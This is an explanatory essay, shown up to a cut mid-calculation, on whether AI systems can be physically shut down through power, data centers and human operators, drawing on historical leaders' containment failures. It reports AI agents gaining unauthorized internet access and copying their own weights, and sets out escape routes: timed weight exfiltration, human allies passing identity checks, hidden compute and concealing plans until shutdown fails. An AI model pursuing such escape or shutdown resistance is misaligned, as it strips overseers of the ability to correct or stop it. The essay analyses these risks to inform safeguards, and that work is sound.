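# Can AI Be Contained Physically? Data Centers, Power and Human Operators as a Means of Shutdown

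## What it means to contain an AI system physically

Physical containment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping or confining it by acting on the hardware, power, network links or people it depends on. An AI system is a program, so it can do nothing unless a machine runs it. People own those machines, pay for the electricity and control access to the buildings, and the program has no guards of its own to keep them out. The question is whether these people could switch the system off if it began to do serious harm.

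In this debate, a kill switch is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, from revoking its credentials to cutting a building's power. Governments disagree about whether AI can be stopped this way. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". When the UK government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to a cyber security bill, it argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, according to *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (2026), a TechRadar opinion piece by a software executive.

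Much of the disagreement is about scale. Michael Vermeer, who has studied worst-case AI scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, said in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone only has to unplug a cable. He called doing the same across the world "an almost impossible thing to do". Most of the cases that worry people fall between these two scales.

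### Butler and Turing

Long before computers existed, writers noticed that machines depend on people. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that in 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a satirical letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that will one day succeed humanity. Butler acknowledged that machines needed people to feed them, repair them when they were "sick" and attend the birth of their young. If humanity vanished, he wrote, they would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. He expected this dependence to last until machines developed their own reproductive organs, which he thought people would gladly help them do.

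The machines' dependence on people did not reassure him, because he thought people also depended on machines. He ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and added that if his readers found this impossible, that would prove their servitude had already begun. The letter is a joke and proves nothing about real machines, but it raises a problem that recurs throughout the modern debate. People may be able to stop a machine but depend on it too much to do so.

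The computing pioneer Alan Turing mentioned switching off the power to machines in a BBC talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?". *Mocking AI Panic*, in IEEE Spectrum, reads his remark about "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a joke with some common sense in it. Turing made the remark as a concession, arguing that even if people could keep machines subservient this way, they should feel humbled as a species. He did not say whether it would work. In another talk from about the same year, he said he expected machines to take control eventually and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which returns to the same theme.

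### What there is to switch off

Turning off Turing's room-sized machine was enough to stop it, but a modern AI model is less tied to its hardware. The model is a file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a very large number of chips adjust the numbers over weeks or months. Running the finished model so that it answers or acts is called serving, and it takes far less hardware than training. Both usually happen in data centers, buildings that house thousands of computers and the equipment to power and cool them.

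Cutting the power stops the computation but leaves the weights intact on the storage drives, so whoever restores the power can start the model again. The weights file can also be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Because serving a model takes much less computing power than training it, the copy doesn't need a site as large as the one that produced it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so copies are on other people's machines from the first day and the developer cannot switch them off.

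"Switching off the AI" can therefore mean several different jobs. The easiest is to stop one running copy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a system for this called Control Room in November 2026, which The Indian Express described in *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* (2026). Each task that a model performs on the company's research machines has an identification number. Before the software that runs the model fulfils a request, it sends this number to a central service for permission. If staff or the monitoring system have stopped the task, the service refuses and the output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. Control Room works like a guarded plug, but in software, and it stops only machines that request permission. A copy of the same model on someone else's chips would not need that permission to run.

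Stopping every copy of an AI system is much harder. As NDTV reported in *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that AI systems can run on computing power outside one's control or outside US jurisdiction. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) splits the response to an escaped system into containment, which halts the incident by acting on the infrastructure the system needs, and neutralization, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the containment. He separates them because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart once power and networks return. A data center shutdown may therefore be evidence only of containment.

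Cutting an AI system's power does not stop effects it has already set in motion. In May 2026, more than 2,000 malicious software packages were uploaded to RubyGems, a public library of code, and researchers later attributed the uploads to a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own through software tools). Cutting the agents' power would not have removed the packages already uploaded. A TechRadar contributor argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the incident, since the failure lay in configuration and monitoring. That is fair about prevention, but a fast shutdown could still have reduced the number of packages uploaded.

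### Loss of control

Physical containment is meant to remedy loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines this as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Other definitions differ slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", so its test is whether people know how to regain it. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, uses a definition in which humans can no longer reliably adjust the system's behavior through oversight, intervention, correction or shutdown. It also distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings.

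Under Bengio's definition, whether control has been lost depends partly on whether people can still shut the system down physically. If somebody can unplug it at a bearable cost, control has not been lost, however alarming the system's behavior. If stopping it means blacking out a region, the case counts as extremely costly, and these are the cases in which Gruetzemacher thinks response plans matter. Where shutdown would be impossible, he sees no use in a response plan and recommends changing the infrastructure in advance so that shutdown becomes merely costly.

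The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions that would have to coincide for such a scenario: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do so. The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which the system works against oversight. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), researchers give this variant priority because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them in practice. They could still shut the system down but don't dare to, which is close to what Butler described.

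In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for active loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks, although in at least one laboratory study a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. The report predates the incidents that summer in which OpenAI agents under test gained internet access without authorization and probed or hacked outside platforms. Even so, Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen up to mid-September.

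### Four conditions for a physical lever

Whether a given lever would stop a given system depends on four conditions, and the lever fails if any one of them does.

Containing an AI system physically requires someone to locate its hardware. Vermeer's confidence in existing security tools assumes that defenders know where the system is running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, list the difficulty of finding the machines among five ways in which a US order to cut the electricity could fail. They think a power shutdown would be most wanted when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. The authorities could then stop a chip without locating it, provided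 that its maker had built in the mechanism.

Someone must also be both able and entitled to act. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a particular switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. A person who is able to act may not be entitled to. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly cut an escaped system's power within the law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is also relative to a group, so some people may have it when others have lost it. A cloud company's engineers might be able to stop a model that its developer can no longer reach, while a foreign government might be unable to reach or stop it.

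The harm a shutdown causes has to be bearable. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data center, which also stops every other customer's work. In the most extreme case on Gruetzemacher's scale, authorities shut down power and production infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He warns that the loss of power could reach life-support equipment. Small shutdowns also have drawbacks. Vermeer expects competitive and operational costs to discourage companies from using a kill switch even where building one is trivial.

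Finally, the action must be fast enough. A lever that works perfectly on one building achieves little if the system is already running in another. The condition can be written as an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the system needs to re-establish itself elsewhere

The time the system needs to escape and the time people need to stop it are both counted from the system's first step toward escaping, not from when somebody notices. The time to stop it should include checking that the shutdown worked, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the questions to settle before anyone orders a shutdown.

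Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent begins sending its own weights out of a data center. Staff notice after 6 hours, managers need 4 hours to agree on a shutdown, and technicians need 1 hour to disconnect the grid supply and the backup generators, so the power goes off 11 hours after the transfer began. The weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the link carries 1 billion bits per second, so the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The agent then needs 10 more hours to obtain machines elsewhere and start the copy. The copy would therefore start after 14.4 hours, and the shutdown succeeds with 3.4 hours to spare.

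If the managers argue for 12 hours instead of 4, shutdown takes 19 hours in total, and the building loses power 4.6 hours after the second copy has started. Even with a switch as quick as OpenAI's 35 seconds in place of the technicians' hour, shutdown would still take just over 18 hours and come too late. Limiting the data center's outgoing traffic to a tenth of the speed would have left enough time even for the slow decision, because the transfer alone would have taken more than 44 hours.

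Most products on sale shorten the time to act, which is often the smallest term. When the security company CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for AI agents in November 2026, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, 2026). Deciding is slow because, as Nitzberg told Hall, "there are people involved", and they may have to choose before they have all the information. They will also have to guess how long an escaped system needs to find new machines, which is the right side of the inequality. A model that cannot get past a cloud provider's identity check may never find any, while a more capable one may need only minutes.

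Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too quickly for anyone to oversee, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which nearly eliminate the decision time. Against a hostile system, he prefers deliberate escalation, with someone authorizing each step. This is reasonable because the drastic steps do great damage, but it keeps the slow human decision in the cases where the system is most likely to be trying to act before people can respond.

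## How human leaders were contained, and what bodies, bodyguards and followers changed

An AI system has no body, bodyguards or sworn followers. Whether this makes it easier to stop than a dangerous human leader depends on what those three things did for real leaders. Adolf Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte are useful cases because the authorities had each man in their power and then lost control of him.

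### Hitler's arrest and early release

On the evening of 8 November 1923, Hitler, the leader of a small extremist party, tried to start a national revolution from a Munich beer hall. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)*, his bodyguard unit and the SA, the party's paramilitary force, surrounded the hall. Inside, he forced the three men who ran Bavaria into a side room at gunpoint, and they agreed to support him. One of Hitler's allies later let them leave, and they ordered the police and army to crush the revolt. Hitler's men had not seized the city's communications centers, so the three could call in forces from outside Munich.

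The next day Hitler led about 2,000 men into the city center. Police stopped them in a shootout that killed four policemen and more than a dozen of his supporters. He fled to a friend's villa outside the city. Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923* reports that police arrested him there on 11 November. His guards and storm troopers had protected him overnight, but they could not hold off police who had orders to stop them.

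Bavaria then imprisoned Hitler and let him go. The national government wanted a special court in Leipzig to try the plotters, but the Bavarian government kept the trial in Munich, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)*. The presiding judge allowed Hitler long propaganda speeches, and the court gave him five years, the minimum for high treason. Koch explains in *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)* that the judges also recommended suspending the rest of the sentence after six months. Hitler was still an Austrian citizen, but the judges ignored a law that required them to deport convicted foreigners. In his closing statement, he had asked them only to let him stay in Germany.

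Hitler left Landsberg prison on 20 December 1924, less than nine months after the verdict. The historian Peter Fleischmann, who studied the prison's records, told The Durango Herald that Hitler had received 330 visitors there. Officials and guards who shared Hitler's nationalism treated him and his fellow Nazis far better than left-wing prisoners who were formally serving the same kind of sentence. He dictated the first volume of *Mein Kampf* to a fellow inmate.

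Prison did not cut Hitler off from his followers either. The Evening Post's *Release of Hitler* (October 1924) reported that the police had blocked an earlier release, alleging that he had helped from prison to merge several illegal groups into the Frontbann. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The SA* credits that work to Ernst Röhm, who kept organizing paramilitaries while Hitler was in prison. The movement could therefore survive its leader's absence. In 1925 the authorities lifted their ban on the party because Hitler had promised to seek power legally.

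Koch thinks that if the court had locked Hitler away for many years or for life, the Holocaust and the Second World War would most likely not have happened. He calls this speculation, and nobody can test it. It is much more certain that Bavaria could have held him longer. His jailers knew where he was, had the legal authority to keep him, had little to lose by doing so and were in no hurry. They met all four conditions for a physical lever, but the lever failed because they did not want to use it. In the race between escape and shutdown, the time needed to decide is unlimited if the decision-maker is unwilling to act.

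### Papen's plan to box Hitler in

The second attempt to contain Hitler was political. Franz von Papen, a conservative, had been chancellor in 1932. German History in Documents and Images' *Weimar Germany, 1918/19–1933* includes a statement by Otto Meissner, President Paul von Hindenburg's state secretary, that Papen lost the post because he wanted to fight the Nazis and the army would not support him. In January 1933 Papen negotiated with the Nazis. He and Hindenburg's inner circle came to accept Hitler as chancellor in a cabinet that conservatives would dominate, and Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January.

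Only two other Nazis joined Hitler's cabinet. Papen, now vice chancellor, expected its conservative majority to restrain Hitler. German History in Documents and Images records his boast that within two months they would have "pushed Hitler so far into the corner that he'll squeak". Hitler had also promised Alfred Hugenberg, another conservative leader, that new elections would not change the makeup of the government, according to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*.

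Papen had counted cabinet seats but overlooked who would control the police. Of the two Nazi ministers, Wilhelm Frick ran the national interior ministry and Hermann Göring became acting interior minister of Prussia, Germany's largest state. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Political Violence in 1933*, Göring ordered the Prussian police in mid-February to help the SA and the SS, a second Nazi paramilitary force, rather than hinder them. He then appointed members of both as auxiliary policemen. Gedenkort Papestraße's *Takeover of power by the National Socialists* puts the number of auxiliaries at 50,000, including some from the Stahlhelm, another right-wing paramilitary group.

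In March and April the authorities imprisoned an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 political opponents. By the end of May the Nazis had forced 70 mayors and some 500 municipal administrators out of their posts. On 14 July Hitler's government banned every party except the Nazi Party, ending Papen's plan after less than six months.

The storm troopers (SA) and Hitler's legal power had both grown since 1923, so their contributions are hard to separate. The SA had about 3,000 members in March 1923 and 445,000 in August 1932. The main difference, though, was that the police fired on the storm troopers in 1923 and had orders to assist them in 1933. After the failed revolt, Hitler had concluded that he could not overthrow the republic by force without the army and police. The SA and SS supplied the men for beatings and mass arrests, and holding office gave Hitler control of the police, who could have stopped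 them.

Such a following was also a danger to its leader. By April 1934 the SA had 4 million members, and Röhm wanted it to replace the army. Hitler had him murdered that summer and relied on the SS instead.

### Napoleon on Elba and Saint Helena

Napoleon's two exiles are closer to an experiment, since largely the same enemies confined the same man twice. When he abdicated in April 1814, the allied powers made him sovereign of Elba, an island about 10 kilometers off the Italian coast. He kept several hundred soldiers of his old guard and a few ships. The British officer assigned to watch him had no authority to hold him there, and was away in Italy on 26 February 1815, when Napoleon sailed for France with about 1,000 men.

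That force was far too small to conquer the country. Near Grenoble, however, the royal troops ordered to stop him refused to fire and joined him, and other units followed. He entered Paris on 20 March, less than three weeks after landing. The king had many more soldiers, but they would not fight for him.

After Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in June 1815, the British sent him to Saint Helena, an island in the South Atlantic nearly 2,000 kilometers from the African coast. He had a small household there instead of an army. More than 2,000 soldiers garrisoned the island, warships patrolled around it, and an officer had to confirm his presence twice a day. He never escaped, and he died there in 1821.

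Britain already had the ships and soldiers for a prison like Saint Helena in 1814. The allies instead offered Napoleon lenient terms on Elba, partly because he still had troops and they wanted him to abdicate quickly. But they left him with transport, armed men and supporters on the mainland. An AI system that was only partly isolated, with an outside connection and people willing to act for it, would be more like Napoleon on Elba than on Saint Helena.

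### How autocrats usually lose power

The cases of Hitler and Napoleon cannot show how often containment works, because they were chosen for being spectacular failures of it. Both men are famous because they came back. Police have jailed many agitators who never troubled anyone again, but those cases rarely appear in arguments about AI. The two cases also can't establish which factor was decisive, since distance, guards, the strength of the French army and Napoleon's political support all changed between his two exiles.

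Systematic counts are a better guide to where a leader's position is weakest. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identified all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost power by nonconstitutional means. He excluded natural deaths and exits through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

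| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls the first group coups, by which he means any forced removal by regime insiders, including civilians in the government or the leader's inner circle. Insiders are still the most common cause when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year. Other datasets show the same pattern but different numbers. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in one dataset, and another lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024.

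These figures cover only leaders who fell, so they do not show how often insiders succeed when they try to remove a leader. Svolik also finds that the most entrenched dictators, who have stripped their allies of the power to threaten them, tend to leave office in other ways. Joseph Stalin died after a stroke, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein. Hitler removed a threat from his own allies when he purged the SA leadership in 1934.

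For most leaders in the sample, though, the people who could stop them were those they relied on every day. Even uprisings can depend on such people. In Romania in December 1989, the army refused to keep using force against protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, treats this dependence as a safeguard that AI could remove. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. If AI systems and robots loyal to one person could do all this work, refusal, including strikes and civil disobedience, might achieve little, and the ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped him to power.

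Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offense, and machines that can do physical work. Forethought acknowledged that this was far beyond the systems of 2025. It worries mainly about a person using AI to take power, but it also considers AI systems that pretend to share that person's aims, help with the coup and later seize power themselves.

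One difficulty with the argument is that until robots can maintain data centers and power plants, a ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would depend on technicians instead. There would be far fewer technicians than soldiers in an army, so they could agree to stop work more quickly, but the ruler could also watch and threaten them more easily. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, which would preserve some of rulers' old dependence on other people.

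### The comparison with an AI system

A human leader's body is a weakness as well as an asset. To arrest Hitler in November 1923, the police had to find one man in one villa, and he could not lead another march while he was in prison. Death also removes a leader permanently, but an AI system that has been shut down can run again from any surviving copy of its weights.

In other ways, a human body is easier to sustain and hide than a large AI model. Hitler needed only a bed and a friend willing to shelter him, while a large model needs many specialized chips and a steady supply of power. A prisoner can also still talk, as Hitler did to his visitors and sympathetic guards. A model cannot persuade anyone while it is switched off, but if its operators isolated it and left it running to study it, it could still try to persuade them.

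Guards lengthen the time that opponents need to act. Hitler's guards gave him one night to win over the army and police. The guards at an AI system's data center work for the company that runs the building and would normally let its technicians through, so the claim that AI is easier to contain is correct on this point.

Followers did more for Hitler than his guards did. The supporters Ziegler names include Bavaria's justice minister and the head of Munich's political police. A substitute for the banned Nazi Party won 17% of the vote in the 1924 Bavarian election. Such people supplied labor, money and political protection. An AI system could get some of this help without devoted followers. Its developer earns money from it, customers may rely on it, and officials may see it as a national asset, so each has reasons to oppose a shutdown. There is also early evidence that some people will help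 or defend AI systems directly.

The usual comparison leaves out Hitler's office, which gave him command of the people who were supposed to restrain him. An AI system could gain similar control without a title. If a company let a model manage the software that grants and revokes access to its machines, the number of employees overseeing the model would matter as little as the majority Papen had in the cabinet.

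These failures had different causes. Bavaria could have held Hitler but lacked the will. The French king wanted to stop Napoleon but could not once his soldiers changed sides, and Papen lost the capacity to stop Hitler when Göring took over the Prussian police. In the last two cases the means of force were still there, but the people who operated them had new loyalties or new orders. A circuit breaker has no loyalties, which is an advantage for anyone trying to stop an AI system, but it still needs a person who is willing to open it and whom nobody else can overrule.

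## The arguments for and against physical containment

The claim that people could always switch off a dangerous AI system rests on three premises:

1. An AI system needs chips, electricity and upkeep to keep running.
2. People control all three.
3. If the system became dangerous, people would withdraw at least one of them in time, wherever the system was running.

The argument for physical containment has three premises: a program needs working hardware, the people who control that hardware would be willing to cut it off, and they would do so in time. If all three are true, people can stop any dangerous AI system. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but critics dispute the other two. Some accept all three and reply that stopping a system doesn't always stop the harm it has begun.

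### Lee on intelligence and physical power

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argues more broadly that power over the physical world takes more than intelligence. In the Faster, Please! interview *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, he said his main reason for not expecting AI to kill everyone was the complexity of the physical world. He said there were too few robots and other machines for a program on the Internet to have large physical effects. In his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

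Lee's favorite example is Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine's electrical grid. Hackers shut down part of the grid, but engineers bypassed the computers and restored the power within hours. The case is weak evidence about what a more capable attacker could do, but it shows that this kind of recovery requires manual controls and staff who can reach them and know how to use them.

Some people who think dangerous AI will arrive soon agree that the physical world would slow it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster interviewed by Rodriguez, has a median date of 2029 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people, but expects physical embodiment to be the main bottleneck once such systems exist in data centers. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes forecasts of very fast progress in robotics for not specifying which problems need solving. Ajeya Cotra,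 who studies AI risk at the research organization METR, expects the bottleneck to be brief. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent radically new technologies within a year or two.

Lee concedes that a rogue AI could do enormous damage if someone connected nuclear missiles to the Internet, or if the AI helped somebody make a new virus. He would guard against this by keeping people in charge of weapons, regulating biology laboratories and making robots and self-driving cars hard to take over. He prefers this to regulating AI models themselves, because he doesn't know what test would show that a model was dangerous.

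That makes Lee's reassurance conditional. He told readers of Understanding AI that people might lack the foresight and discipline to keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure. One reader objected that keeping it out would also sacrifice a lot of productivity. The dependence Lee relies on is real, but businesses and armies have reasons to reduce it.

### Allies, remote machines and safe property

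Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies, which could also earn money, recruit allies and operate robots or military equipment remotely.

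Comparing AIs to people on another planet is a good answer to the claim that something without a body must be harmless, but it doesn't answer the unplugging argument. Those people would have their own food and power, while the AIs would run on machines that people on Earth could switch off. Karnofsky concedes that the possibility of unplugging "would make life harder for AIs", but thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown.

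AIs could resist physical containment without owning anything, because the people who control the hardware might be on their side. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could win allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. These allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities might not recognize the danger. Alternatively, AIs could disguise their activity on their developer's own servers. A secure site could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

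None of this requires AIs to be smarter than people. Karnofsky assumes that each can do roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. Their advantage is in numbers, which he estimates by comparing the computation needed to train a system with the computation needed to run it. He supposes that training the first such system, around 2036, takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for one year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

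Such a population would be vulnerable because, by the same figures, hundreds of millions of copies would need about as much hardware as the training run did. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers were, so he thinks the AIs would need safe property. He says a modest amount could house a huge population, but that depends on how efficient the hardware is. If one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, it can run ten copies at his assumed rate. A million copies would then need 100,000 chips, which is a very large data center and difficult to hide. Ten thousand copies would need only 1,000 chips, and an operation of that size could pass for an ordinary business. A hidden population would therefore be much smaller than the one that makes his scenario alarming, unless the AIs found far more efficient ways to run themselves, which he expects them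 to try.

Lee answered Karnofsky while replying to readers of Understanding AI. He assumed the AIs had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, then asked how they would build an army that could overpower civilization. In most of the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory would also need many skilled workers, some of whom would realize what they were building and report it. A remote Pacific island would offer more privacy, but the AIs might spend years building ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but Lee thinks a global war requires heavier equipment. He acknowledged that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

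Lee's argument is persuasive about building an army, but containment can fail long before that. An escaped AI that only wanted to keep running would need rented servers and a few people to sign contracts, and neither would attract as much attention as a weapons factory. The argument offers some reassurance that such an AI would struggle to conquer anything, but people would still have failed to switch it off. Other readers pointed out that the AI might not need committed allies. A person can already earn money remotely and pay strangers to do physical work in distant cities. Automated systems also direct many people's work, so whoever controlled one could direct those workers without their knowledge.

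Karnofsky's main scenario also requires AIs across the world, including those people rely on for help, to work together against humanity. He assumes they would, and argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not help, because the outcome would depend on the AIs' total strength compared with that of humans. But one of Lee's readers questioned whether even a single AI would be aligned with itself, given that individual people and companies often aren't. If some AIs reported others' secret property, it would be much harder to keep.

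A second scenario in Cold Takes requires less cooperation. If developers deliberately ran only a few human-level AIs, large amounts of computing power would remain available for rent. One AI could escape, make a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and use its earnings to rent more machines. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The scenario depends on a single AI getting past its developer's security and finding someone willing to host it. A human ally could pass cloud providers' identity checks on the AI's behalf, which models could not reliably do by themselves in early 2026.

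### Acting before the shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who campaign against building superhuman AI, dispute the assumption that people would act in time. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would understand its vulnerability to shutdown better than its operators did, and would therefore hide its plans until it could no longer be stopped. By the time operators noticed an escape attempt, the AI might already be running in a hostile state's data center, or a smaller version of it might be running on stolen computers.

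Such a system would take its first steps toward escape in secret, so they would take longer to detect, and it would already have somewhere to go. A faster kill switch would therefore do little to help. The argument requires much greater capability than Karnofsky's does, particularly in planning, deception and breaking into computers, but far fewer AIs. One would be enough, and it would have to coordinate only with its own copies.

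However, an AI that anticipates its operators' defenses may still be unable to get past them. Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that the defenses will have gaps a superhuman AI could exploit. They cite humanity's poor record in cybersecurity, which makes this assumption plausible but does not prove that every defense would fail. Some precautions also work even if the staff suspect nothing. A strict limit on a data center's outgoing traffic, for example, slows the theft of weights. But developers would have to impose such limits before they had a reason to distrust the model, when doing so is least convenient.

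An AI that escaped would still depend on people for power and repairs, but defenders would have to find its new machines, and the owners of those machines might refuse to turn them off. A capable AI would therefore do best to escape to places that are hard to find or beyond its opponents' reach. Stolen computers would help it only if they could run a useful version of the model.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI companies will miss the warnings that come before a successful escape. They say companies repeatedly saw models planning to steal their own weights and dismissed each case, citing reasons such as the model's incompetence or the test's artificial design. Both reasons can be correct for a particular test, and companies have since paused some models and training runs over safety concerns. But a model's incompetence is no longer reassuring once a better model arrives, so a company that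 relies on this reason needs to reconsider it with every release.

### Hesitation

People can fail to act even when they see the danger. The main example in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. The board had the formal power to remove him and used it, but reinstated him under pressure. Senior employees were about to receive payouts worth millions of dollars from a share sale that would have collapsed without him. Shutting down an AI system would similarly harm identifiable employees, shareholders and customers, while the benefit, a lower risk of an unknown disaster, would be spread across everyone.

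The Altman case is weak evidence about how people would respond to danger, because the essay itself accepts that the dispute was about control, not safety. A reader commented that the board had support until people decided it had no good reason for firing Altman. On that reading, a shutdown would hold if those ordering it could explain why it was necessary. But they might not be able to explain it in time, because evidence about a deceptive AI system could be technical, confidential or incomplete when they had to decide.

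In the essay's other cases, officials received explicit warnings. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. Before Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, too late for more than 70,000 people to leave. Delay seemed reasonable at each point because the forecast might improve. Officials who act early also have trouble proving they were right, since the disaster they prevented never happens. Because these examples are memorable failures, they cannot show how often officials wait too long, but they do show that officials sometimes fail to act in time on a clear warning.

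The decision to shut down a model may also be harder to carry out than pressing a button. To stop GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT when the essay appeared, OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT and several services for outside developers. Microsoft ran its own copies, and either company might have had uncataloged experimental ones. In 2016 Microsoft switched off Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to produce offensive posts, 16 hours after releasing it. A week later the company accidentally turned it back on during testing.

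Hesitation matters even if the AI is not especially capable and no AIs cooperate with each other. Shutdown also becomes harder to carry out as the number of deployments grows. Second Thoughts proposes settling as much as possible in advance: who has the authority to order a shutdown, what evidence justifies one, and how engineers would carry it out everywhere at once. An independent body would hold the authority, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failing rocket. Rehearsals would reveal forgotten copies of the AI. Even so, the essay calls relying on shutdown an extremely questionable safety plan, because events might move too quickly and the AI might disguise its actions too well.

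### Economic dependence

Shutting down a system becomes more disruptive as more people rely on it. *Un-unpluggability*, a LessWrong essay prompted by a question from UK Foreign Office officials, lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: fast gains in power, gains or aims that people cannot perceive, redundancy, others' dependence on it, defenses and the ability to replicate. Any one of them could be enough. Developers have commercial reasons to build in some of these properties. Engineers already make online services more reliable by designing them to keep running when some of their machines lose power, which also makes the services harder to stop.

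The essay argues that dependence on an AI system creates opposition to its removal as well as costs, because everyone whose income or way of life relies on the system has some reason to resist. It then becomes unclear who "we" are in "we can just unplug it." The essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems will add to this pressure. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes a related warning in Anthony Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* that increasingly capable AI systems will absorb power from people instead of giving them more.

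A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the decision. Let p be the probability that a system will cause a catastrophe unless people shut it down, L the loss from the catastrophe and S the cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when

p × L > S, or p > S / L

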